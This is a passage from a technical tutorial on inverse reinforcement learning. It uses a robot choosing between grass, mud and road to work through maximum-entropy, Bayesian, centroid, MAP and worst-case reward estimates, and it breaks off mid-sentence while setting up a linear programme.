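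Finding $\theta$ amounts to maximising the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, $\theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. Its gradient is the expert's features minus the model's:

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta.$$

If the expert uses a feature more than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes up.

For the robot, keep the cost of a road cell at 1 and start at $g = 3$, where both routes cost 6. The model then expects half the trips to cross the grass, which is one grass cell per trip on average, but the operator averaged 0.2. The gradient for $g$ is the difference, 0.8, so $g$ rises. It stops when the model's odds equal the operator's nine to one:

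$$2g - 6 = \ln 9, \qquad g \approx 4.10.$$

For mud, the operator's count and the model's are both zero, so the gradient is zero at every step and $m$ stays at its initial value. If that value is 0, a planner given $(4.10, 0)$ in the new yard crosses the grass for a penalty of 4.10 instead of taking the road for 7, then crosses the mud for 0 instead of taking the road for 4. A robot that follows the model's random policy makes these choices with probabilities 0.948 and 0.982. If the true penalties are 9 for grass and 10 for mud, the total penalty is 19 for the planned trip and 18.8 on average for the random policy, compared with 11 for staying on the road.

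The figure of 4.10 depends on the assumed temperature and the list of available routes as well as the ten trips. The calculation used a temperature $\alpha$ of 1. The temperature is the inverse of $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula and measures how careless the operator is. In general, $2g - 6 = \alpha \ln 9$, so when $\alpha$ is above 3.64, $g$ exceeds 7 and the robot takes the road at the first crossing. Adding the second detour, which is identical to the first, lowers the odds of each detour against the grass to 4.5. The same nine detours in ten trips then imply a smaller penalty for grass, $g = 3.75$.

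### Environments with chance in them

The exponential formula works when the agent's actions fully determine the path. When the environment is random, the probability of a path also depends on chance. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying $e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}$ by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

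Gleave and Toyer give an example in which the model goes wrong. An agent can reach a good state, worth 1, by a safe two-step route, or it can try a short cut that leads to the good state half the time and to a state worth $-100$ otherwise. Moving the transition probability into the exponent turns it into a penalty of $\log 2$ on the lucky outcome, as if the agent could choose that outcome by accepting the penalty. The model gives the unlucky outcome almost no probability, though a real agent that tries the short cut will get it half the time. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the model predicts that it will take the short cut, even though the safe route always has the higher expected return.

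The cause is that the entropy of a whole path has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's transitions. Maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the part from the agent's choices, with each action conditioned on what the agent knows when it acts:

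$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the causal entropy. Maximising it subject to feature matching gives a policy that one can compute backwards from the end of the task, much as in ordinary planning:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

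These equations differ from standard value iteration only in replacing the maximum over actions with a soft maximum, the log of a sum of exponentials. The learning algorithm alternates between solving them for the current weights and moving the weights by the expert's features minus the model's. In a deterministic environment, the transitions contribute no entropy, so the old method and the new one agree.

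Because this procedure also maximises likelihood, engineers can replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer warn that the feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

The 2010 paper tested the method on deliberately flawed demonstrations. These were five 100-step flights in a simulated helicopter-hovering task, generated by adding noise to an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning learnt a poor cost function because no cost function made those flights optimal. A controller that fully optimised the maximum-causal-entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. That result depends on the true cost being quadratic and concerns the same helicopter the learner trained on.

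### The taxi experiment

The 2008 paper's main test used the Pittsburgh taxi routes on which maximum margin planning did only slightly better than guessing the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest for training and the remaining 7,403 trips for testing. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and used 22 features to describe the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns. Each method had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

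| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy scored best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant, but planning with the Boltzmann model's weights came within about a point of it on the distance measure.

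Ziebart and colleagues explain the remaining gap with an example. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A Boltzmann model assigns probabilities action by action, so it gives 50 per cent to the separate route and 25 per cent to each of the others. The percentages can change on the way back, because the routes branch in different places. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions. Whether that is an improvement depends on the map. If the two routes that share a stretch differ only in which side of a car park they pass, a driver may well see two options, in which case 50 per cent for the separate route is the better guess. The robot's duplicate detour raised the same difficulty.

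All the test trips came from the same city and fleet as the training trips. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about prediction in conditions the training data cover, but very little about prediction on terrain the drivers never encountered.

### A worst-case guarantee about prediction

The maximum-entropy distribution is the safest prediction in a precise sense. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution $P$ over paths, and the expert then takes a path $\zeta$. The forecaster's log loss is $-\log P(\zeta)$, which is small if $P$ gave the path a high probability and huge if it gave the path a probability near zero. An opponent chooses the expert's actual distribution $\tilde P$, which can be any distribution whose average features equal $\tilde f$.

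If the forecaster announces $P_\theta = e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}/Z(\theta)$, with $\theta$ fitted so that the features match, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_\zeta \tilde P(\zeta) \log P_\theta(\zeta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta \cdot \tilde f.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\tilde P$, so the opponent's choice does not affect the loss. If the forecaster announces any other forecast, the opponent can choose $\tilde P = P_\theta$ and cause a larger loss. The maximum-entropy forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case loss. Ziebart and colleagues extend a theorem of Grünwald and Dawid to prove the same for causal entropy, where the forecaster predicts one action at a time.

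In the yard with two detours, the forecast of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.95 no matter how the operator chooses between the detours. A forecast of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have an expected loss of 2.30 if the operator always used the second detour.

The guarantee has the same form as a safety guarantee, but the opponent varies the expert's behaviour in the training yard rather than the reward, and the loss measures surprise rather than damage. The penalty for mud, $m$, is not part of this game, so $m = 0$ and $m = 10$ give identical forecasts and losses. In the new yard, the choice between them determines whether the robot drives through the mud and gives up 6 units of reward.

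That difference matters only if the robot leaves its training yard. In a new environment, it needs the true reward, or at least a range of candidates that includes it, as Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns fitted to people's behaviour under one policy may fail once the policy changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the critique as the reason to seek the true reward and not just one that reproduces the observed behaviour.

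### What the fit leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit an expert who maximises value plus $\alpha$ times causal entropy. Suppose the observer knows the expert's policy $\pi$ perfectly. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the expert's best policy and $v$ its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

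Every fitting reward has this form for some $v$, because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads, and we can infer only the combination from behaviour. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because those in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free values, one per state. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping, averaged over the training dynamics.

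The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. (This log-policy reward appears again later as an average over the fitting rewards.) In the robot's training yard, the reward is $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for turning onto the detour, $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for turning onto the grass and zero for any other move, since the rest of each route is forced. It reproduces the operator's behaviour as well as terrain costs do, but it penalises grass only at this one fork in this yard. The robot can reuse the estimate of 4.10 elsewhere only because of the terrain features, which the engineer supplied.

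Cao and colleagues also show the ambiguity numerically. They generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, gave a learner the exact optimal policy, and fitted rewards from six random starting points. The fits reproduced the policy with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but failed to recover the true reward. More data could not have helped, because the learner already had the exact policy.

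So something other than the likelihood determines which reward the algorithm returns. For the robot, this was the starting value of $m$. If the engineer had started at 5, the same algorithm would have returned $m = 5$ and the robot would have gone round the mud. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the choice explicit by selecting a least-squares representative of the fitting rewards, and bounds the error in estimating it from finite data. This makes the answer reproducible, but the bounds apply only to the distance from the representative, which need not be the expert's reward.

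Regularisation is the more common tie-breaker, and it has a statistical justification. Observed feature averages are uncertain, so one can ask the model to match each of them only to within some tolerance. As Ziebart and colleagues explain, citing work by Dudík and Schapire, this is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of each weight, with a larger penalty where the uncertainty is larger. This is sensible for prediction but awkward for the robot, because the less the engineer knows about a terrain, the less the reward discourages crossing it. A tolerance of 0.1 grass cells per trip lowers $g$ from 4.10 to 3.87, and any tolerance for mud lowers $m$ to 0.

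Some tie-breakers are accidental. Gleave and Toyer report that many implementations treat the reward after an episode ends as exactly zero, and that some neural networks can only output rewards of one sign. If every reward is positive, an agent learns to avoid ending the episode, regardless of the demonstrations. They cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that an agent in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, appears competent if it receives the same positive reward at every step until the episode ends. On a benchmark like this, a reward-learning method can look successful only because of the sign of its output.

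### Restricting the reward to states

Fu, Luo and Levine tried to remove the unwanted value function in their 2018 method, adversarial IRL, which Gleave and Toyer describe in detail. It trains a policy together with a classifier that tries to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The classifier computes a score $u(s,a)$ and estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert as

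$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{u(s,a)}}{e^{u(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $u(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the policy maximises the score plus its own entropy. If training reaches the optimum, the policy equals the expert's, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Without further structure, the method therefore returns the reward with $v = 0$.

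Fu and colleagues therefore built the score from two learnt functions of the state:

$$u(s,a,s') = \rho(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ is meant to absorb the value function and leave the reward in $\rho$. It does so, up to an added constant, provided that the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and training reaches a global optimum. Training is not guaranteed to reach one.

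The environment must also link all its states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A grid where every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell does not meet this condition. If its cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so cells reachable from a common cell share a colour and no link joins white to black. One can then add $c$ to the reward of every white cell and subtract $c/\gamma$ from that of every black cell without changing the agent's behaviour. But if the agent can later stay put and $c$ is large, the altered reward will make it stop on a white cell and collect $c$ at every step. If the original grid had allowed staying put, all its cells would have been linked and this ambiguity would not have arisen.

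Gleave and Toyer could not establish whether standard benchmarks satisfy the condition. Cao and colleagues found Fu and colleagues' version imprecise about the role of actions. For example, an agent with only one action can have all its states linked, but its behaviour gives no information about its reward. Cao and colleagues prove that linking is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state offers at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

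Cao and colleagues also give a test for whether a state-only reward can explain a policy. Most policies fail it because it imposes many more equations than unknowns. Restricting the reward to states is therefore a substantive claim about the expert, and one can check it, at least when the policy is known exactly. This doesn't help with the mud, because the theorems assume that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state, and the operator's ten trips contain no choice that involves mud.

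### Experts who never slip

Suppose the operator had taken the detour ten times out of ten. Matching those odds would require $2g - 6 = \ln(10/0)$, which no finite $g$ satisfies. The likelihood keeps rising with $g$ and has no maximum. This case falls outside the theory, because Ziebart and colleagues assume that the fitted distribution gives every option some probability, and an expert who never uses an option violates that assumption.

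In general, let the expert always take the path $\zeta^*$. The loss on each demonstration is

$$-\log P(\zeta^*) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{\zeta \neq \zeta^*} e^{-\theta \cdot (f_{\zeta^*} - f_\zeta)}\Big).$$

The exponents contain the margins by which the expert's path beats each alternative. If all the margins are positive, scaling up $\theta$ increases them all and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during fitting. The smallest margin then dominates the sum because its term shrinks most slowly. Among weight vectors of a given large length, the one with the lowest loss therefore very nearly maximizes the smallest margin. The direction of $\theta$ converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, as in logistic regression.

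With the bound $g \le 9$ in place, the robot's fit would end at $(9, 0)$, the same reward that Ng and Russell's linear programme returned. The difference between $g = 9$ and $g = 4.10$ comes from a single trip across the grass. In practice the engineer would probably stop before $g$ reached 9, because gradient ascent from $g = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 needs about 7,500 steps to pass 7 and about 400,000 to reach 9. Whether the robot crosses the grass would then depend on when the engineer stopped training.

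### Randomness as protection against reward errors

A different result seems to offer more comfort. A policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises its worst-case reward over a certain set of altered rewards. Take a state with $k$ actions and let an opponent add $\Delta(a)$ to the reward of each, subject to

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_a e^{-\Delta(a)/\alpha} \le 1.$$

The opponent can lower the reward of some actions only by raising that of others. Its most damaging choice is $\Delta(a) = -\alpha \log\big(k\,\pi(a)\big)$, which cuts the reward of the actions the policy favours and raises that of the ones it neglects. The policy's expected reward then changes by $\alpha H(\pi) - \alpha \log k$, where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the action choice in that state. Since $\alpha \log k$ is a constant, maximising the worst case is the same as maximising reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy. In longer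 problems the argument applies state by state. (A similar duality holds for penalties that keep a policy close to a trusted one, which engineers use against reward hacking.)

This robustness is real, but the formula, not the demonstrations, determines the set of altered rewards. At the robot's second crossing, the two actions have learnt rewards of 0 for mud and $-4$ for road. At temperature 1, the constraint lets the opponent lower the reward for mud by less than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas the rewards that fit the demonstrations allow mud to be as low as $-10$. The opponent's best move also raises the reward for the road by 3.3, which the feasible set rules out because the reward for each road cell is fixed at $-1$. The policy therefore guards against rewards outside the feasible set but not against most of the rewards in it.

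Raising the temperature at which the robot acts enlarges the set. The temperature would have to exceed $10 / \ln 2 \approx 14.4$ for the set to include a mud penalty of 10. At that temperature the robot acts almost at random, and it still drives into the mud 57 per cent of the time.

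## Averaging over the rewards that fit

The maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods leave the robot's penalty for mud at zero, or wherever the fit happened to start, because no demonstration involves mud. Averaging treats this gap in the data differently, since every penalty that fits counts towards the result. The centroid of a bounded feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ is the average of its rewards, with weights $w(R)$ from a prior:

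$$\bar R = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{F}} R\, w(R)\, dR}{\int_{\mathcal{F}} w(R)\, dR}.$$

With equal weights, the centroid of the robot's rectangle is its midpoint, $g = 6$ and $m = 5$. A planner given these penalties crosses the grass, for a penalty of 6 instead of 7 by road, and goes round the mud, for a penalty of 4 instead of 5. The mud penalty is half of the engineer's upper bound and did not come from the demonstrations. The robot would have gone through the mud if that bound had been below 8, and would have stayed on the road at the first crossing if the upper bound for grass had been above 11.

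### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the weights from the data as well as from the prior. They start with a prior $P(R)$ over rewards, assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, and apply Bayes' theorem to the observed state-action pairs $(s_i, a_i)$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s_i, a_i)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q^*_R(s_i, a)}}.$$

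This posterior gives more weight to rewards that were plausible beforehand and that predict what the expert did. The average reward under it is the posterior mean. The centroid is the special case in which the data rule out some rewards completely and do not favor any of the rest.

Suppose the robot's engineer starts with a uniform prior from 0 to 9 for the grass penalty $g$ and from 0 to 10 for the mud penalty $m$, and sets $\beta = 1$. After the ten trips, the posterior for $g$ peaks at 4.10, the maximum-entropy estimate, but its mean is 4.36. The mean is higher because nine detours in ten trips are much more likely under a penalty somewhat above the peak than under one equally far below it. The posterior for $m$ is the same as the prior, so its mean is still 5. The robot crosses the grass and goes round the mud, as it did with the centroid.

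Posterior means rarely have a formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate them by sampling. Their algorithm walks at random over a grid of reward vectors, moving to a neighbour with a probability that depends on how plausible it is relative to the current vector. Each comparison requires an optimal policy, but a small step usually leaves that policy unchanged, so the algorithm keeps the old one and repairs it only when another action becomes better. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert: one that had stopped learning early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

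Sampling scales poorly, which long confined the method to small problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit an approximate posterior over the optimal action values $Q^*$ instead. Computing $Q^*$ from a reward means solving a planning problem, but the reverse takes one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\big].$$

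The method learns from raw pixels. It averaged 19.7 points in the Atari game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong imitation method that produces only a single estimate.

### Why the average reward is enough

With a whole distribution over rewards, one might expect to have to score every policy against every reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is unnecessary. Take the average regret of a policy $\pi$ and split it in two:

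$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')\Big] - \mathbb{E}_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big].$$

The first term is the value one could achieve on average by knowing the reward in advance. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it makes no difference to which policy is best. In the second term, value is the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measure does not depend on the reward. The average therefore passes through:

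$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[R \cdot \eta^\pi\big] = \mathbb{E}_R[R] \cdot \eta^\pi = J_{\bar R}(\pi).$$

Minimising average regret is thus the same as maximising value under the average reward, which is an ordinary planning problem. Lazzati and Metelli show that this holds for any weighting of the rewards, in a new environment and under a limit on some cost. Only the occupancy measures and the set of permitted policies change.

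For the robot, with equal weights over the rectangle, one can check the result by working out both quantities for every route:

| First crossing | Second crossing | Average cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | mud | 11 | 2.13 |
| grass | road | 10 | 1.13 |
| road | mud | 12 | 3.13 |
| road | road | 11 | 2.13 |

The two columns differ by 8.87 in every row, which is the average cost for a robot that knows $g$ and $m$ before it sets out.

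Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem more broadly than their proof allows. They measure the loss from each starting state, combine the losses with any $p$-norm, and claim that optimising the average reward minimises the expected combined loss. The proof works for the sum of the losses but not, for example, for the largest loss. Suppose rewards A and B are equally likely and the agent may start in either of two states. In the first state, one option loses 1 under A and the other loses 1.1 under B. In the second, one option loses 1 under B and the other loses 1.1 under A. Each option loses nothing under the other reward. In each state, the average reward favours the option that loses 1, so the larger loss is 1 under either reward. Switching to the other option in the second state makes the larger loss 1.1 under A and 0 under B, which averages 0.55.

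### Goals and dynamics that break the proof

The proof needs a goal that is linear in the reward. Goals that reflect an attitude to risk usually aren't. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives an example from the training of language models on human feedback. It treats $e^{r/\alpha}$, suitably scaled, as the probability that a response with reward $r$ is optimal, and averages that probability over an uncertain $r$. The reward that then takes the place of the mean is

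$$\alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\alpha}\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[r].$$

This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the exponential curves upwards. Uncertainty therefore makes a response look better. For the robot's rectangle with $\alpha = 1$, the effective penalties fall to 4.79 for grass and 2.30 for mud, so the robot drives into the mud. Reversing the sign in the exponent makes large losses count for more. With the same set of rewards and the same weights, the penalties then become 7.21 and 7.70, and the robot stays on the road throughout.

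The proof also requires the occupancy measure to be independent of the reward. Bayesian IRL usually treats the transition probabilities as known, although *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the inference to them. If the dynamics are uncertain and related to the reward, averaging the reward alone gives the wrong answer. Suppose the mud is equally likely to be wet or dry. Dry mud has no penalty and takes one step to cross. Wet mud has a penalty of 3 per step and takes three steps because the wheels slip. Multiplying the average penalty per step, 1.5, by the average number of steps, 2, gives 3, which makes the mud look better than the 4 cells of road. But the total penalty for crossing is either 0 or 9, so its true average is 4.5. The independence assumption also fails if the robot can learn about the reward on its way, because its route then depends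 on which reward is true.

### Closed forms for the average

Lazzati and Metelli found settings in which the centroid needs no sampling. They allow a separate reward for every state and action, with no features such as terrain. Any reward that makes the expert optimal then splits into two parts:

$$R(s,a) = \Big[V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big] + A(s,a).$$

Here $V$ is the optimal value function, and the bracket is the shaping term. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures what the agent loses by taking action $a$ once, so it is zero for the expert's action and zero or negative for any other. Lazzati and Metelli bound the size of $V$, let the advantage of each action the expert rejected range from $-C$ to 0, and weight every reward within these bounds equally. Positive and negative values of $V$ cancel, so the shaping term averages to zero. The advantage of each rejected action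 averages to $-C/2$.

After rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in the states the expert visits. In an unvisited state, the expert's choice could have been any of the $k$ actions, so each gets $1/k$.

For a noisy expert, the observed probabilities determine the advantages, so only $V$ is left to average over. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the average reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ if the expert visits every state. The simplest reward in Cao and colleagues' formula is therefore also the average under this prior. Under the Boltzmann model, the average is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ minus its largest value in that state. At the operator's fork, this gives $0$ for the detour and $-2.20$ for the grass.

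One can calculate all these rewards from a record of the expert's actions, without a model of the environment. For a deterministic optimal expert, the estimate is exact once the data include every state the expert visits. If there are 20 such states and each has at least a one in ten chance of appearing in a trajectory, 60 trajectories are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is exact.

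### The same actions under new controls

To test such rewards in a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent could press one of four arrows or stay put. In the new grid, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs certain cells were off limits. One expert moved right for a few cells and stopped, and another chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities. For both experts, planning with the centroid produced a policy close to one designed to imitate the expert, by making its occupancy measure in the new grid as close as possible to the expert's in the old one. Under both policies, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions. The imitating policy gave more weight to states that the expert visited often, whereas the centroid weighted all visited states equally.

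Replaying actions makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, as a driver might value signalling before a turn, but less sense if the expert pressed the right arrow to get somewhere. Suppose the expert pressed right in four cells to reach a charger, then stayed there. In the reversed grid, an agent that starts in the same place must press left four times to reach the charger, earning nothing, and then earns 1 per step by staying there. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this plan is worth 16.3, so the agent goes to the charger. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the plan is worth only 0.8, and the agent can get 2.2 by alternately pressing right, which moves it left into an unvisited cell, and pressing left to come back.

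If the expert visited every cell, even a patient agent would miss the charger. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, without extra constraints, planning with the optimal-expert or Boltzmann centroid then copies the expert's preferred action in every state, whatever the new dynamics. The reason is that each state offers an action with the highest possible reward, so the agent never has to go anywhere to earn more. An expert who headed for the right-hand wall from every cell would produce an agent that heads for the left-hand wall. (The causal-entropy centroid is slightly different, because its best reward is higher in states where the expert hesitated less, so the agent has a reason to seek those states out.)

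This behaviour is consistent with the linearity proof, since the policy does have the lowest average regret over the rewards that Lazzati and Metelli allow. But for every reward in their set that favours one place, another disfavours it equally, so averaging leaves only the preference for particular actions. They acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found the log-policy reward unreliable in new environments. The robot avoids this problem because its reward depends only on terrain.

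### The search for a neutral prior

Lazzati and Metelli show that putting equal weight on every reward in the usual cube, with entries between $-1$ and 1, favours some policies over others, so it is not a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about the expert's reward.

Their example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the second state, where both actions keep it forever. A very patient agent cares only about the reward it ends up collecting at every step. Consider the policy that stays in the first state and would choose the first action in the second. It is optimal when staying in the first state has the highest reward, followed by the first action in the second state and then the second action. That is one of six possible orderings, so the policy gets a sixth of the cube (a volume of $8/3$ out of 16),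 less than the quarter it would get if the four policies had equal shares. The two policies that leave get a third each. Before seeing any data, a person with this prior would therefore think the expert twice as likely to leave as to stay, because the second state has two chances of offering a high reward.

The corrected prior bounds values and advantages instead of rewards. The same range of values and advantages covers a larger volume of rewards for some policies than for others. This volume scales with $|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the bound on values for each policy to cancel this factor, so every deterministic policy gets the same share, which is a quarter in the example.

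That neutrality holds in the training environment but can disappear in a new one. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with another two-state problem. In training, both actions in the first state keep the agent there, and each is optimal under half of the rewards. In the new environment, the second action moves the agent to the other state. If the limit on advantages is twice the limit on the long-run reward per step, staying is optimal under a third of the rewards and leaving under two thirds.

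Neutrality between policies also depends on how one lists the actions. Adding a second, identical detour to the robot's old yard would raise the detour's prior share from a half to two thirds. Lazzati and Metelli show that the cube's biases among deterministic policies cancel out when one averages over all possible dynamics, so the cube is not biased in every sense. They use their corrected prior to weight policies equally. They do not claim that experts' rewards follow it, which would be strange because the prior changes with the environment. For the robot, the engineer's knowledge of mud helps more in choosing a reward than any such weighting could.

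### The average or the most probable reward

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) object that the posterior mean can contradict the demonstrations. A Boltzmann posterior gives some weight to every reward the prior allows, including rewards under which the expert's actions were mistakes. These rewards can move the average away from the rewards that fit.

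A chain of five states illustrates this. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between them, so the best policy always tries to move right. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and must infer the two end rewards. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the posterior mean reward makes it optimal to stay at the left end. With a uniform prior, the resulting policy is wrong in two states.

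Choi and Kim instead use the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the single reward with the highest posterior density, which gives the right policy in both cases. They find it by gradient ascent and show that several earlier methods, including maximum-entropy IRL, are MAP estimation with particular priors and likelihoods.

The objection doesn't apply to a centroid over an exact feasible set. For an optimal expert, the inequalities that define that set are linear, so any average of rewards in the set also satisfies them. Every reward in the robot's rectangle has $g \ge 3$, so the average does too. The conflict arises only when the model allows for mistakes by the expert. Overruling the expert may then be reasonable, because by the linearity proof the resulting policy has the lowest average regret under the posterior. Someone who is sure that the expert never errs should use a larger $\beta$,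 which moves the posterior and its mean into the feasible set.

Choi and Kim's experiments favour MAP, but less clearly than they suggest. In gridworlds with a Gaussian prior that matched the true rewards, MAP did better than the posterior mean in all four comparisons, both in policy value and in distance from the true reward weights. With a uniform prior, MAP's policies did better in three of the four comparisons, but its weights were further from the true ones in all four. The Gaussian result is also odd, because if the prior and the model of the expert are right, no estimator has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean. A consistent win for MAP on distance therefore suggests that the expert did not behave as the model assumed, that the sampler had not converged, or that ten data sets were too few.

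MAP has the same trouble with mud as the earlier methods. Under a uniform prior, $m$ stays at the optimiser's starting value, and under a Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero, $m$ is 0. Ramachandran and Amir show that MAP with a Laplacian prior becomes Ng and Russell's algorithm when the expert is optimal and the policy is fully known. They also warn that when the posterior has several peaks, the highest peak may represent the posterior poorly.

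### What an average hides

The robot's chosen route is best under only 40 per cent of the rewards in the rectangle. The centroid does not show this, because a planner treats an average penalty of 6 exactly as it would a penalty known to be 6.

Bajgar and colleagues' experiments show how far results can spread around an average. They generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells and gave the learner five short demonstrations in each, which covered at most 25 cells. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the best policy under the true reward, planning with the posterior mean scored 112.1 on average over the posterior, but only 59.9 in the worst tenth of cases. It scored 75.4 under the true reward. (Optimising for the worst tenth directly raised that figure only to 62.1, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same kind of posterior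 to bound a policy's losses.)

Unlikely but very large penalties are a bigger problem. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the grass hides a ditch, which would make the penalty 100, and otherwise keeps the range from 3 to 9. The average penalty rises from 6 to 6.94, which is still below 7, so the robot crosses the grass. It would take the road only if the ditch penalty were above 106.

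A gambler can accept a 1 per cent chance of a large loss on each of many independent bets, because the wins and losses even out. The robot's trips are not independent, because they all share the same true reward. If there is a ditch, every crossing yields 93 less reward than taking the road, and the robot keeps crossing until someone notices.

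## Planning for the worst reward that fits

The average reward sent the robot across the grass even when there was a 1 per cent chance of a ditch. Worst-case planning ignores how likely each reward is. It scores every policy by its lowest value over the feasible set and picks the policy with the highest score:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} J_R(\pi).$$

This is the maximin rule. Raising the penalty for grass or mud never increases the total reward of any of the robot's routes, so the worst reward for every route is the corner of the rectangle where the penalty is 9 for grass and 10 for mud.

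| First crossing | Second crossing | Worst total cost |
|---|---|---|
| grass | mud | 19 |
| grass | road | 13 |
| road | mud | 17 |
| road | road | 11 |

The robot takes the road twice, at a total cost of 11 whatever the true costs of grass and mud. The maximum-margin programme also set grass at 9, but it set mud at 0. Both methods' answers depend on the engineer's bounds. Here, the robot would have left the road at the grass crossing if the upper bound for grass had been below 7, and at the mud crossing if the upper bound for mud had been below 4.

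### A game against an opponent who picks the reward

One can treat the formula as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The planner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward in $\mathcal{F}$ that is worst for that policy. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a real opponent. A robot playing laser tag has to reach a goal past sensors that the other side has hidden. The robot has the possible sensor locations but not the actual ones, and each placement gives a different vector of costs.

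The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so listing them all is hopeless. Occupancy measures avoid the list. They form a polytope, and value is linear in them, so for a finite set of rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ the game becomes a linear programme:

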